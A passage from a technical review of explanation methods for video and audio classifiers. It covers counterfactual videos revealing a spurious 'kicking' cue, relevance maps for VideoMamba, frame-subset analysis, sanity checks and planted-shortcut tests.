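On facial emotions, the noise scores better than BTTF on every measure, but it shows a person nothing about what the classifier uses. BTTF's videos show changed expressions, and Wang and colleagues accept that the existing measures cannot capture this advantage. A high flip rate shows that the search succeeded, but not that the visible change flipped the prediction.

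The moving shapes provide a better check, because the direction of movement defines the classes. In the examples shown, BTTF turned a shape moving down into one moving left, right or up, so it can change movement and not just texture. But a shape that moves towards the top may also end up nearer to it, so the classifier could be using the final position rather than the direction of movement.

Wang and colleagues report no flip rate for the action classifier, which produced the kicking case, and no scores over a set of videos. In one example, PGD noise again kept the video more similar to the original than BTTF did, and the classifier was more confident in its new prediction with PGD. They also show examples in which a person waving a hand instead takes a selfie, points at something or staggers.

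### Stepping back instead of kicking

According to the class list in NTU's *Action Recognition Datasets*, "kicking" in NTU RGB+D is an interaction between two people. Kicking an object is a separate class, "kicking something".

When Wang and colleagues set "kicking" as the target, the generated videos consistently contained no kick. Someone stepped backward, and the classifier predicted "kicking". The researchers then found many training videos in which one person kicks while the other moves back to dodge. They concluded that the model wrongly classifies the retreat as kicking.

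If they are right, the retreat is a spurious cue, because a person can kick someone who stands still, and people also step back from opening doors.

Short training clips are unlikely to be the cause. The researchers resampled every video to 33 frames and gave the classifier 16 of them, taking every second frame. Each clip therefore spanned 31 of the 33 frames and included nearly the whole action. However, a kick is quick and may be clearly visible in only a few of those 16 frames. If the retreat lasts longer, it would be the easier cue to learn.

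Someone looking at a relevance map could easily have missed this error. In a real kicking video, both people are part of the action, so relevance on the person who dodges would look reasonable.

### Other explanations for the backward step

The generated videos show that the classifier sometimes predicts "kicking" when nobody kicks, but the step backward may not be the reason. Stepping back also changes a person's posture and size in the picture, and the search may add faint patterns that a viewer overlooks. PGD noise could also flip this classifier's prediction, despite its adversarial training.

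Varshney and colleagues found such unintended changes in their own videos, for example around a microphone in front of a speaker's face. To remove them, they generated a second video from the same noise without guidance from the classifier. They kept the changes only where the two generated videos clearly differed and restored the original pixels everywhere else. The flip rate fell from 100 to 79 percent, so in about a fifth of the videos the changes they kept were not enough to produce the target prediction.

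Bender and colleagues point out that even a realistic change can be an adversarial example if it exploits a local quirk of the classifier. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) checks for this in images by testing whether the counterfactual also flips the prediction of a retrained model. A quirk in one set of weights would be less likely to carry over to the retrained model than a cue in the training data.

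The diffusion model can also add movements that aren't needed for the classification. In one test, Wang and colleagues turned a salute into cheering. With inversion, the person raised both arms on the spot. Without it, the person stepped to the right first. The classifier's confidence was 98 percent in both cases, so the step was unnecessary. For actions, the researchers set the number of inversion rounds by hand, using fewer when the original and target actions were very different, but they don't report the number for the kicking videos.

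Accidental movements probably wouldn't go backward every time, so the consistent result counts against this explanation. But the researchers don't report how many kicking videos they generated. They had also adapted the diffusion model to the NTU RGB+D training videos, so it had learned from the same scenes of people dodging kicks. A simple control would be to generate videos from the same first frames without the classifier, and others with different target classes. If people stepped back in 95 of 100 videos made for "kicking" but in only 5 of 100 made without the classifier, the diffusion model's own tendency to produce backward steps could not explain the difference.

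The fixed first frame may also influence the result. If it shows one person, a correct example of "kicking" requires a second person to enter the scene, which is a large change, and the style loss would penalise any new colours. A step backward is much easier to generate, so the search could find one even if the classifier responds just as strongly to real kicks.

Bender and colleagues recommend generating several counterfactuals for each input, because finding one cue doesn't rule out others. In their example, a classifier's prediction changes from "blond" to "non-blond" either when the hair becomes darker or when the person gains a beard.

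### Whether other classifiers share the error

Wang and colleagues describe the classifier as state of the art, but this is truer of its design than of its accuracy. It mislabels almost half of the videos, though guessing among the 60 classes would be right only 1.7 percent of the time. They do not report its accuracy on "kicking" alone, and a better classifier trained on the same videos might not make this error.

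Adversarial training may have contributed to the error. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analysed a simple linear model with separate genuine and spurious features. Adversarial training made the model rely more on the spurious features under two common measures of attack size. Under a third, this happened only if the spurious features were larger in scale than the genuine ones. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports counterexamples to this effect with weaker attacks.

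Research on photographs gives some reason to expect that ordinary classifiers make the same error. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (*Spurious Features Everywhere*, 2022) used an adversarially trained network to search for spurious cues in ImageNet, because an ordinary one would have produced only meaningless noise. They found 322 cues in 233 classes, and most of them also affected a wide range of ordinary networks. A first check for kicking would be to run the generated videos through a Video Swin classifier trained without attacks.

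### The missing test on real videos

Wang and colleagues report no test on real videos of people stepping back without a kick. Neuhaus and colleagues ran the equivalent test for photographs. A bird feeder was visible in about 15 percent of the training pictures of hummingbirds, so they collected real photographs of feeders with no hummingbird. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled some of these photographs "hummingbird", including some that showed bees on the feeder. The photographs contained no traces of a generator that could have affected the labels.

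NTU RGB+D contains other classes in which people may step back, such as "pushing", "punch/slap" and "staggering". The classifier learned to give those videos labels other than "kicking", so it might label them correctly and still mistake stepping back for kicking in other videos. People often step back when pushed, which suggests that this movement alone was not enough to separate "kicking" from "pushing" in training. The classifier may combine it with another cue, such as the distance between the two people or the way the person leans.

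New recordings could separate the kick from the retreat. Two actors would perform four versions of the same scene, and the researcher would count how often the classifier predicts "kicking". The percentages here are invented to show how to read the result:

| | Partner steps back | Partner stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Kick | 80% | 30% |
| No kick | 60% | 5% |

With these numbers, the retreat raises the rate by 50 to 55 points and the kick by only 20 to 25, so the classifier would be using both but relying more on the retreat. The 60 percent would also be an estimate of how often the classifier gives a false positive when someone steps back in a real video, which the generated videos cannot provide. The partner should be visible in all four versions, because "kicking something" could be a reasonable label for a person who kicks alone.

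An easier version would use the software that removes people for background swaps to erase the kicker from existing test videos and leave the person who dodges. Erasing the dodger instead would provide a comparison with similar editing artefacts. For those videos, the researcher should count "kicking something" as a correct answer.

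## Testing whether the maps themselves can be trusted

Relevance maps are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which frames a trained network relies on. Researchers therefore test the methods that produce the maps by removing the frames a map ranks highest, scrambling the network's weights, or training a network on a shortcut they planted. These tests catch different errors, so a method can pass one and fail another. For example, one method for the video network VideoMamba passes the scrambled-weights test but favours the first frames of a clip even when the clip is pure noise.

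### How VideoMamba's scan favours the first frame

VideoMamba is a state-space model, a network that works through a video as one long sequence. It cuts each frame into 196 patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. A 16-frame clip becomes 3,136 tokens, ordered from the first frame to the last. The classifier bases its prediction on an extra token, the class token, which comes before all the others.

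Each layer scans the sequence in both directions and carries information along in a running memory, the state. In the forward scan, the class token comes before all the video tokens and receives nothing from them. In the backward scan it comes last, right after the first frame. At every step, the network shrinks the old state and adds the new token:

state(s) = a(s) · state(s−1) + b(s) · u(s)

Here u(s) is the content of the token at step s, b(s) sets how much of that content enters the state, and a(s), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state remains. Suppose a clip has three frames with one token each, every token adds 1 to the state, and a is always 0.5. After the backward scan has processed all three frames, ending with the first, the third frame contributes 0.25, the second 0.5 and the first 1. The first frame therefore makes up 57 percent of the state, regardless of what it shows.

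READ, the method that Trędowicz and colleagues propose, uses the same arithmetic to explain a prediction. For a given clip, the values of a and b are fixed. The state at the class token, which they call the readout, is therefore an exact sum with one term per token:

contribution(s) = a(s+1) · a(s+2) · … · a(end) · b(s) · u(s)

READ works out how far each contribution raises or lowers the class score and adds up the results over all layers. This step is approximate, because it ignores how later layers transform what earlier ones pass on. To score whole frames, READ also corrects for position:

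frame score = average relevance of the frame's tokens / √(average reach of the frame's tokens)

A token's reach is its contribution computed without its content and without plus or minus signs. It estimates how much could arrive at the readout from that position, whatever the frame shows. In the three-frame example, the reaches are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If relevance followed the same pattern, the division would leave scores of 1, 0.71 and 0.5, removing only part of the first frame's advantage. Keeping the signs also helps READ. If some of a frame's tokens raise the class score and others lower it, a larger reach enlarges both the positive and negative contributions, so their sum may not grow.

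### How READ compares with MambaLRP

MambaLRP, the variant of LRP for state-space models, has rules that keep total relevance constant even when a and b change. Trędowicz and colleagues compared it with READ, Layer-CAM and Integrated Gradients. As controls, they added a map that always marks the centre and a random map, neither of which depends on the network.

The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. The table gives results for the middle-sized of three VideoMamba networks. It has two columns for each dataset, one for ranking whole frames and one for ranking individual patches across the whole clip. COIN is a collection of instructional videos.

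| Method | Something-Something V2, frames | Something-Something V2, patches | Kinetics, frames | Kinetics, patches | COIN, frames | COIN, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 0.154 | 0.390 | 0.144 | 0.452 | 0.298 | 0.547 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.474 | 0.139 | 0.547 | 0.253 | 0.610 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.217 | 0.074 | 0.245 | 0.138 | 0.265 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.302 | 0.049 | 0.258 | 0.063 | 0.243 |
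| Random | −0.025 | −0.031 | −0.024 | −0.029 | −0.018 | −0.032 |
| Centre | −0.010 | 0.100 | −0.010 | 0.053 | −0.003 | 0.006 |

READ ranks frames better than MambaLRP on COIN and, by a tiny margin, on Kinetics. MambaLRP does better on Something-Something V2 and in all three patch rankings. In the smallest network, MambaLRP ranks frames better on all three datasets. Over 54 combinations of dataset, network size and type of test, the two methods' average ranks were not statistically different. READ's clearest advantage is memory. A version that processes one layer at a time needs 0.05 GB beyond what the network itself uses, compared with 3.46 GB for a fast version of MambaLRP.

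The centre control scores 0.100 on patches in Something-Something V2 without using the network, probably because the objects people handle tend to be near the middle. Annotators drew boxes around hands and objects in that dataset, and the control's highest point fell inside a box in 70 percent of frames. Integrated Gradients also scored 70 percent, Layer-CAM 66, READ 81 and MambaLRP 90. Without the control, 70 percent might have looked like good grounding. SoccerLens did not include such a control.

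COIN also marks when each step of a procedure takes place. READ's highest-scored frame fell within the marked step in 53 to 59 percent of clips, depending on the size of the network, and MambaLRP's in 47 to 50 percent. A randomly chosen frame would fall within the step about half the time, so even READ is only modestly better than chance.

### Bias in the map or in the network

Trędowicz and colleagues also counted how often each method gave the first frame the highest score, using 300 clips from each dataset. With no preference for any position, this would happen in about 6 percent of 16-frame clips and 3 percent of COIN's 32-frame clips. These are the results for the middle-sized network:

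| Method | Something-Something V2 | Kinetics | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 89.3% | 86.7% | 71.7% |
| MambaLRP | 35.7% | 67.0% | 12.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.7% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| READ | 6.7% | 28.0% | 3.7% |

READ is close to chance on two datasets, but on Kinetics it picks the first frame about twice as often as Integrated Gradients does.

Some real clips may show the best evidence in their first frame, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 40 clips of random noise. With the network trained on Something-Something V2, the correlation between a frame's score and its position was −0.72 for MambaLRP, meaning earlier frames scored higher. For READ it was 0.07, about the same as for a random map. With the Kinetics network, READ still had a correlation of −0.29, compared with −0.51 for MambaLRP.

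The order of the scan can therefore produce a pattern in the map without any evidence in the video. But the pattern may be correct, because early frames fade less and the network itself may rely on them more. A faithful map should then show that reliance. On Something-Something V2, MambaLRP had the stronger tendency to highlight the first frame and also the better deletion and insertion results. Dividing by reach, together with READ's other adjustments, lowered READ's frame score on that dataset from 0.174 to 0.154 but raised it on Kinetics from 0.128 to 0.144.

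A researcher could separate the two kinds of bias by replacing the first frame of each noise clip with different noise, then doing the same with a middle frame. If replacing the first frame changes the class score much more than replacing the middle one, the bias is in the network and the map shows it correctly.

READ may also miss some of what the network uses. VideoMamba multiplies the output of each scan by a second set of values, the gate. Trędowicz and colleagues processed one clip with the gate values of another, using 40 pairs of clips per dataset. The network then predicted the other clip's class in 88 percent of pairs on Something-Something V2 and 92 percent on Kinetics. When they transferred the settings of the scan instead, this happened in at most 2 percent. They take this as support for READ, which includes the gate as a fixed multiplier. But because READ treats the gate as fixed,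 it assigns a frame no relevance for changing the gate.

### Frames that matter and frames that suffice

Shapley values average a frame's effect over selections of the other frames. Price and Damen note that the method also works for whole clips when a network averages its clip scores. These clip-level values could show whether a few clips decide the label of a long video.

The method in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* looks instead for a few frames that preserve the prediction on their own:

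1. Remove the frame whose absence leaves the class probability highest, and repeat until none is left. The order of removal ranks the frames.
2. Add the frames back in reverse order until the probability is no more than 10 percent below its value for the full clip.
3. Set these frames aside and search the remaining ones for another set.

Copies of the nearest earlier frame that is still present fill the gaps. Analysing a 16-frame clip takes 135 runs of the network.

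The study compared this ranking with others by insertion score, where higher is better:

| Network and dataset | Subset search | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Shapley estimate | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC3-18, UCF101 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| R3D-18, UCF101 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| V-JEPA 2, Something-Something V2 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
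| TimeSformer, Something-Something V2 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The subset search has an advantage in this comparison because it selects frames by the same class probability that the insertion test measures. The Shapley estimates are no better than a random order for any of the networks, but they came from a sample of frame selections that may have been too small to rank near-identical frames. Price and Damen's own method also uses a model that accepts fewer frames, so the result is weak evidence against their method.

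MC3-18 needed an average of 1.1 frames out of 16, and its accuracy was 84 percent with those frames and 85 percent with full clips. A single frame is therefore enough for this network to make its prediction on most UCF101 clips. This may explain why it classified only 20 percent of "handstand walking" videos correctly and labelled nearly 30 percent of the rest "handstand pushups", since a still picture of someone upside down fits both. TimeSformer needed 2.8 of its 8 frames on Something-Something V2. The published frame counts for R3D-18 and V-JEPA 2 are identical at all six thresholds tested, which suggests a copying error, so neither set is safe to use.

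The network did not necessarily rely on the frames that are sufficient for its prediction. V-JEPA 2 had an average of 3.6 separate sufficient sets per video, so its prediction could often stay the same when one set was removed. The search also looks for the most favourable frames. One frame may be enough for "tennis" even if each of the other 15, shown alone, would lead to a different label.

### How removal changes the input

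When removing part of a clip lowers the score, the cause may be the unfamiliar filler instead of the lost evidence. The subset study measured how much different fillers changed V-JEPA 2's predicted probabilities on Something-Something V2. Copying the nearest earlier frame changed them by 108 on the study's scale, blending the neighbouring frames by 144, filling the gap with average values by 187, and filling it with zeros by 190.

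A small change doesn't prove that a filler is good, since copied frames leave the setting in place.

State-space models can also process a shorter sequence, so Trędowicz and colleagues repeated their tests by dropping tokens instead of filling gaps. The choice affected which version of READ looked better. READ lowers the relevance of patches on which the network's layers disagree. On Something-Something V2, weakening this adjustment made the patch ranking score better when they filled the gaps and worse when they dropped the tokens.

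Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, examined removal inside image classifiers. They used pairs of pictures with and without a cue, such as the water behind a bird. Both pictures went through the network, but at one layer the researchers replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the cue-free picture. They then measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue).

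Suppose the score is 10 with the water and 6 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 6.4, it removes 90 percent of the water's effect, so W is 0.9. The same replacement at a late layer might lower the score only to 9.6, which makes W 0.1. In 86 to 93 percent of the image–cue pairs, W eventually fell to a low value and stayed there over successive layers, typically starting 57 to 66 percent of the way through the network.

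Wang and Lu describe this as classifiers continuing to use cues after their removal, which is easy to misread because the cue was still in the picture and the earlier layers had already processed it. If a researcher deletes the cue from the pixels before running the network, the later layers receive no trace of it. The result is more relevant to Grad-CAM, which usually takes its map from the last convolutional layer. By that layer, much of the water's influence may have moved to other locations, so the enlarged map could place the relevance somewhere else in the picture.

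On the bird pictures, removing the cue from the pixels raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 75.8 to 85.7 percent, but lowered it from 98.1 to 93.0 percent where the background matched the bird. The network may have lost a helpful cue in those matching pictures, or the editing may have made them look unnatural.

### Scrambling the network

Randomisation checks change the network but keep the input the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random values in 17 stages, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. The untrained C3D network used as a control for the border effect is a version of this check. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them.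 This network could only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, as it should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. In the tests of selective relevance, Guided Grad-CAM's unfiltered maps overlapped most with moving areas. Moving people and objects have many edges, so that overlap may be weak evidence of what the network used.

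Integrated Gradients maps of a bird still resembled the bird after the researchers had randomised several stages of the network, but the signs of the relevance no longer matched those in the original map. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so it largely preserves the outline of the input. For example, if four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 1 and random gradients of 3, −2, 0.5 and −4, the products are 0, 0, 0.5 and −4. The relevance still falls on the two bright pixels, although the gradients are meaningless. A display that shows only the strength of the relevance would hide the change in signs.

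Whether a method passes a sanity check can depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tests methods on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, because they highlighted that object and their maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random network.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 explanation methods on eight image classifiers and found that rankings based on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. A good record on C3D, which is a convolutional network, is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a video transformer.

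Trędowicz and colleagues ran the weight check on VideoMamba. On Something-Something V2, the correlation between maps made before and after randomising the weights was at most 0.06 for all four methods, and 0.05 for MambaLRP. Yet MambaLRP strongly favoured early frames on noise. A low correlation shows that the maps as a whole change with the weights, but the check doesn't test whether the trained network's maps favour certain positions.

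They also compared each method's maps for the predicted class and the runner-up. The correlation was 0.71 for Layer-CAM, 0.70 for MambaLRP, 0.45 for READ and 0.32 for Integrated Gradients. If the maps for "pushing" and "pulling" are nearly the same, they can't explain why the network chose one class over the other. Some similarity is reasonable, though, because the same hand and object are evidence for both.

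### Planted shortcuts in still images

A map can depend on the network's weights and still fail to reveal a shortcut. To test for this, researchers need a network whose shortcut they already know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created such networks for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

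They then confirmed that the network had learned the shortcut by adding the cue to pictures it had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction changed to the planted class. They classified a network as relying on the cue if the prediction changed more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it changed less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class.

If the network relied on the tag, an ideal map of a tagged picture would mark only the tag. The table shows how closely the maps matched this ideal, where 1 means identical. A good method should score high for the shortcut network and low for the normal one.

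| Method | Hand X-rays, shortcut network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, shortcut network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the picture. On the dog photographs, the two networks are hard to tell apart, and the gradient maps match the ideal better for the network that ignores the tag. Someone who saw only that network's maps could wrongly conclude that it relied on the tag. The high scores may be partly due to the measure itself, because the ideal map is mostly blank and an entirely blank map could match it well. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was the shortcut.

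A user may not know about the tag and may inspect only pictures without it. On hand X-rays without the tag, the similarity between the maps of the shortcut and normal networks was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues use a rule of thumb that similarity below 0.4 is weak, so the maps from those three methods did differ. They still conclude that the maps would not alert the user. A user normally has only one network, and the maps of two normal networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations help users detect unknown cues and argues that some explanations may be effective.

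Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Among those who had not heard about possible spurious cues, people shown no explanation of the shortcut network's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad maps the median was 3, the middle of the scale, so the maps may have raised doubts but did not lead people to reject the network. Among people told which cues to look for, only those using TCAV gave a median rating below 3. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures, so a user has to suspect the tag before testing for it.

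The researchers advise anyone who suspects that a classifier relies on a visible cue to make relevance maps of inputs that contain the cue, for the class associated with it. For a logo in mushing videos, this would mean explaining the "mushing" score of clips that show the logo.

### Laughter, wind and a ticking clock

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested explanations that vary over time, as frame scores do. They trained sound classifiers on five classes. Instead of mixing sounds, they planted each shortcut by selecting recordings. In one training set, for instance, every applause recording also contained laughter. They tested each classifier with and without the accompanying sound. Recall here is the average of the shares of target and non-target recordings that the classifier got right:

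| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Description from the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None related to clocks |

Recall fell significantly for four pairs, which Bolaños and colleagues take as evidence that the classifiers had learned those shortcuts. For the dog and the clock, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.433).

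The size of the drop can be misleading because the recordings differ in other ways. A classifier trained on birds without wind had a recall of 84.5 percent on the windy test set and 76.2 percent on the test set without wind. Windy recordings were therefore easier even for a classifier that had not learned the shortcut, and this 8.3-point difference may account for nearly half of the 17.6-point drop. For applause, the same comparison strengthens the evidence for a shortcut, because the classifier trained without laughter did worse when laughter was present.

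To explain a prediction, the researchers silenced 100-millisecond segments and measured how the output changed. They kept the most important tenth of each recording and had six audio-language models describe it. A language model then summarised the descriptions of 30 recordings per class, and an idea counted only if at least three of the six models supported it.

The explanations clearly identified three of the four shortcuts. For birds, they gave only "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the recordings to discover the wind. The descriptions may be at fault rather than the timing, because other summaries also contained errors, such as "explosion" for applause. The explanations did not falsely report a shortcut for clocks, and they never described the accompanying sounds for classifiers trained without them.

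### What each test catches, and a design for video

| Error | Test that can catch it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture produces the pattern | Maps of noise clips or of an untrained network | Whether the network itself has the same bias |
| The map is insensitive to the model | Random weights or shuffled labels | Maps that change with the model but mark the wrong evidence |
| The map misses a shortcut | A planted cue that the model provably uses | Shortcuts unlike the planted one |
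| The map raises a false alarm | The same cue shown to a model that provably ignores it | False alarms about other cues |

The planted-shortcut studies by Adebayo and by Bolaños and their colleagues used still images and sound. A similar video test could use three training sets, each with a different cue planted in its "tumbling" clips: a logo visible in every frame, a white flash in one randomly chosen frame, or a slow camera pan. For each cue, one network would train on the set containing it, and a second would train on clips in which the cue appears equally often in every class and so does not help predict the class. Adding the cue to clips of other sports would confirm that the first network relies on it and the second does not.

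Maps of both networks would then show how often a method misses a shortcut and how often it marks one the network doesn't use. The logo tests whether a map marks the right place in the picture, and the flash tests whether it marks the right frame. If a method detects the flash in frame 1 but misses it in frame 8, its bias toward certain frame positions is hiding real evidence. The pan would probably be the hardest cue to recognise, because it moves the whole picture and, like the blurred background, has no object for the map to mark.
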